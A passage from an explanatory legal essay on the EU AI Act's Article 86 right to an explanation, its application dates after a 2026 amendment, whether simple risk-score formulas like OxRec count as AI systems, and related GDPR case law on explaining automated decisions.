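Article 86 gives a person affected by an organisation's decision the right to ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision is based on the output of an Annex III system and has legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, allows EU or national law to make exceptions.

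This right applies even when the software did not make the decision alone, so it suits risk scores. A prisoner denied parole could ask whether his score had counted and what else had. He would not necessarily get the formula. An answer such as "you were refused because of two recent assaults, and the score supported that decision" might be enough, and Górski would probably find it more useful than a list of weights.

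Article 86 may leave a gap where one body runs the software and another makes the decision, because it refers to a decision by the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system. Dutch probation officers ran OxRec and reported the results, but judges passed the sentences. A defendant might have to argue that the court was also using OxRec when it relied on the probation report. That argument is reasonable, since a court could otherwise avoid the duty by having another body run the program, but the text does not settle the question.

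Patients get much less from Article 86. The right to an explanation covers systems listed in Annex III, but a treatment recommender that counts as a medical device is high-risk under the product rules instead. The doctor would benefit from Articles 13 and 14, while the patient would have to rely on the doctor and on ordinary consent law. Annex III includes a few medical uses, such as software for emergency triage and tools that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for health care. A patient refused publicly funded treatment might therefore have a right to an explanation, while a patient given the wrong drug would not have one.

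Even the doctor's protection under the AI Act could shrink. The 2026 amendment requires the European Commission to specify, by August 2027, where existing product laws already protect people as well as the Act does. The Commission can then limit the Act's corresponding duties for those products, including duties under Articles 13 and 14, but only if the overall level of protection stays the same.

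### When the European rules apply

The amendment postponed many, but not all, of the rules for high-risk systems. The dates below come from the consolidated version of the Act in Holistic AI's *Article 113* and from the amendment.

| Rule | Starts to apply |
|---|---|
| Ban on predicting crime solely from profiling or personality traits | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 86, the right to an explanation | 2 August 2026 |
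| Articles 13 and 14 for risk scores in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 14 for medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. The amendment postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* also shows that the general starting date did not change.

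It is much less clear whether anyone can use the right yet. Article 86 covers "high-risk" systems, but Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. A prison could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. A prisoner could reply that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", which already exists. He could add that lawmakers delayed the other rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that a prison doesn't need a technical standard to explain a decision.

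The prisoner's argument is good, but the amended Article 111 is a second obstacle. It generally applies the Act to organisations using older high-risk systems only if the design of those systems changes significantly after the new rules start. Read literally, this exempts risk scores already in use, even from Article 86. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their systems change. The 2024 Act already contained that deadline, although the law firm Cooley lists it as an extension.

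A prisoner with an unchanged risk score may therefore have to wait until August 2030 for a right that officially began in August 2026. If a court accepted his reading of Article 86 and did not apply the exemption for older systems, he would have the right now. The prison might then have to explain a score before Article 13 required the developer to supply the information needed.

### Is a simple formula an AI system?

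These duties apply only if the tool is an "AI system". The Act's definition covers a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions. OxRec shows why this definition is hard to apply to a risk score.

The Act arguably covers OxRec because its weights came from data on past prisoners, and the software uses them to predict what a new person will do. The output can affect someone's liberty, which is the kind of harm the Act is meant to prevent.

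The opposing argument is that the software itself learns nothing. Once the researchers had set the weights, a probation officer could have worked out the same score with a calculator. The Act's preamble distinguishes AI from simpler traditional software, and the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 exclude some basic prediction systems, such as a program that forecasts a value from its past average. A formula that weights many factors is more complex than an average but much simpler than a neural network.

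The same question arises for RisCanvi, which uses logistic regression. If such formulas fall outside the Act, Article 86 would give people a right to an explanation when a neural network scores them but not when a points table does. Developers would also have a reason to choose simple models, which Rudin might welcome. But exempting simple formulas would make sense only if they needed less supervision, and OxRec's errors, which went undetected for a long time, suggest that they don't. It would be safer to define the duty by how the score is used.

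### Explanations and trade secrets in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also lets people subject to certain automated decisions ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22, on 27 February 2025.

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy. She asked Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, how it had reached that result. Dun & Bradstreet argued that the details were trade secrets.

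The court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. For the invented risk score, this could be "at 25, you would have been rated medium risk".

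Trade secrecy did not automatically defeat her request. If a company believes an explanation would reveal protected information, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National law can't require the company to win every time. The Wisconsin court had no comparable procedure for Loomis. It accepted that COMPAS was secret and told judges to use it carefully.

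The GDPR applies to hospitals, but this right mainly covers decisions made solely by automated means, and a doctor normally decides on treatment. The Court of Justice interpreted this category more broadly in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, which treated a credit score as an automated decision because lenders relied on it so heavily. A patient could try the same argument if a hospital followed a program's advice almost automatically. Her case would be harder to make if her doctor had examined her and considered other drugs.

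The ruling has even less force in criminal justice. The GDPR does not cover authorities when they process personal data to prosecute crimes or carry out sentences. Directive 2016/680 applies instead. It restricts fully automated decisions, but its right of access does not include information about the logic involved. EU data protection law therefore gives a prisoner refused parole a less clear right to reasons than a customer refused a phone contract, though national law or the right to a fair trial may still help a defendant.
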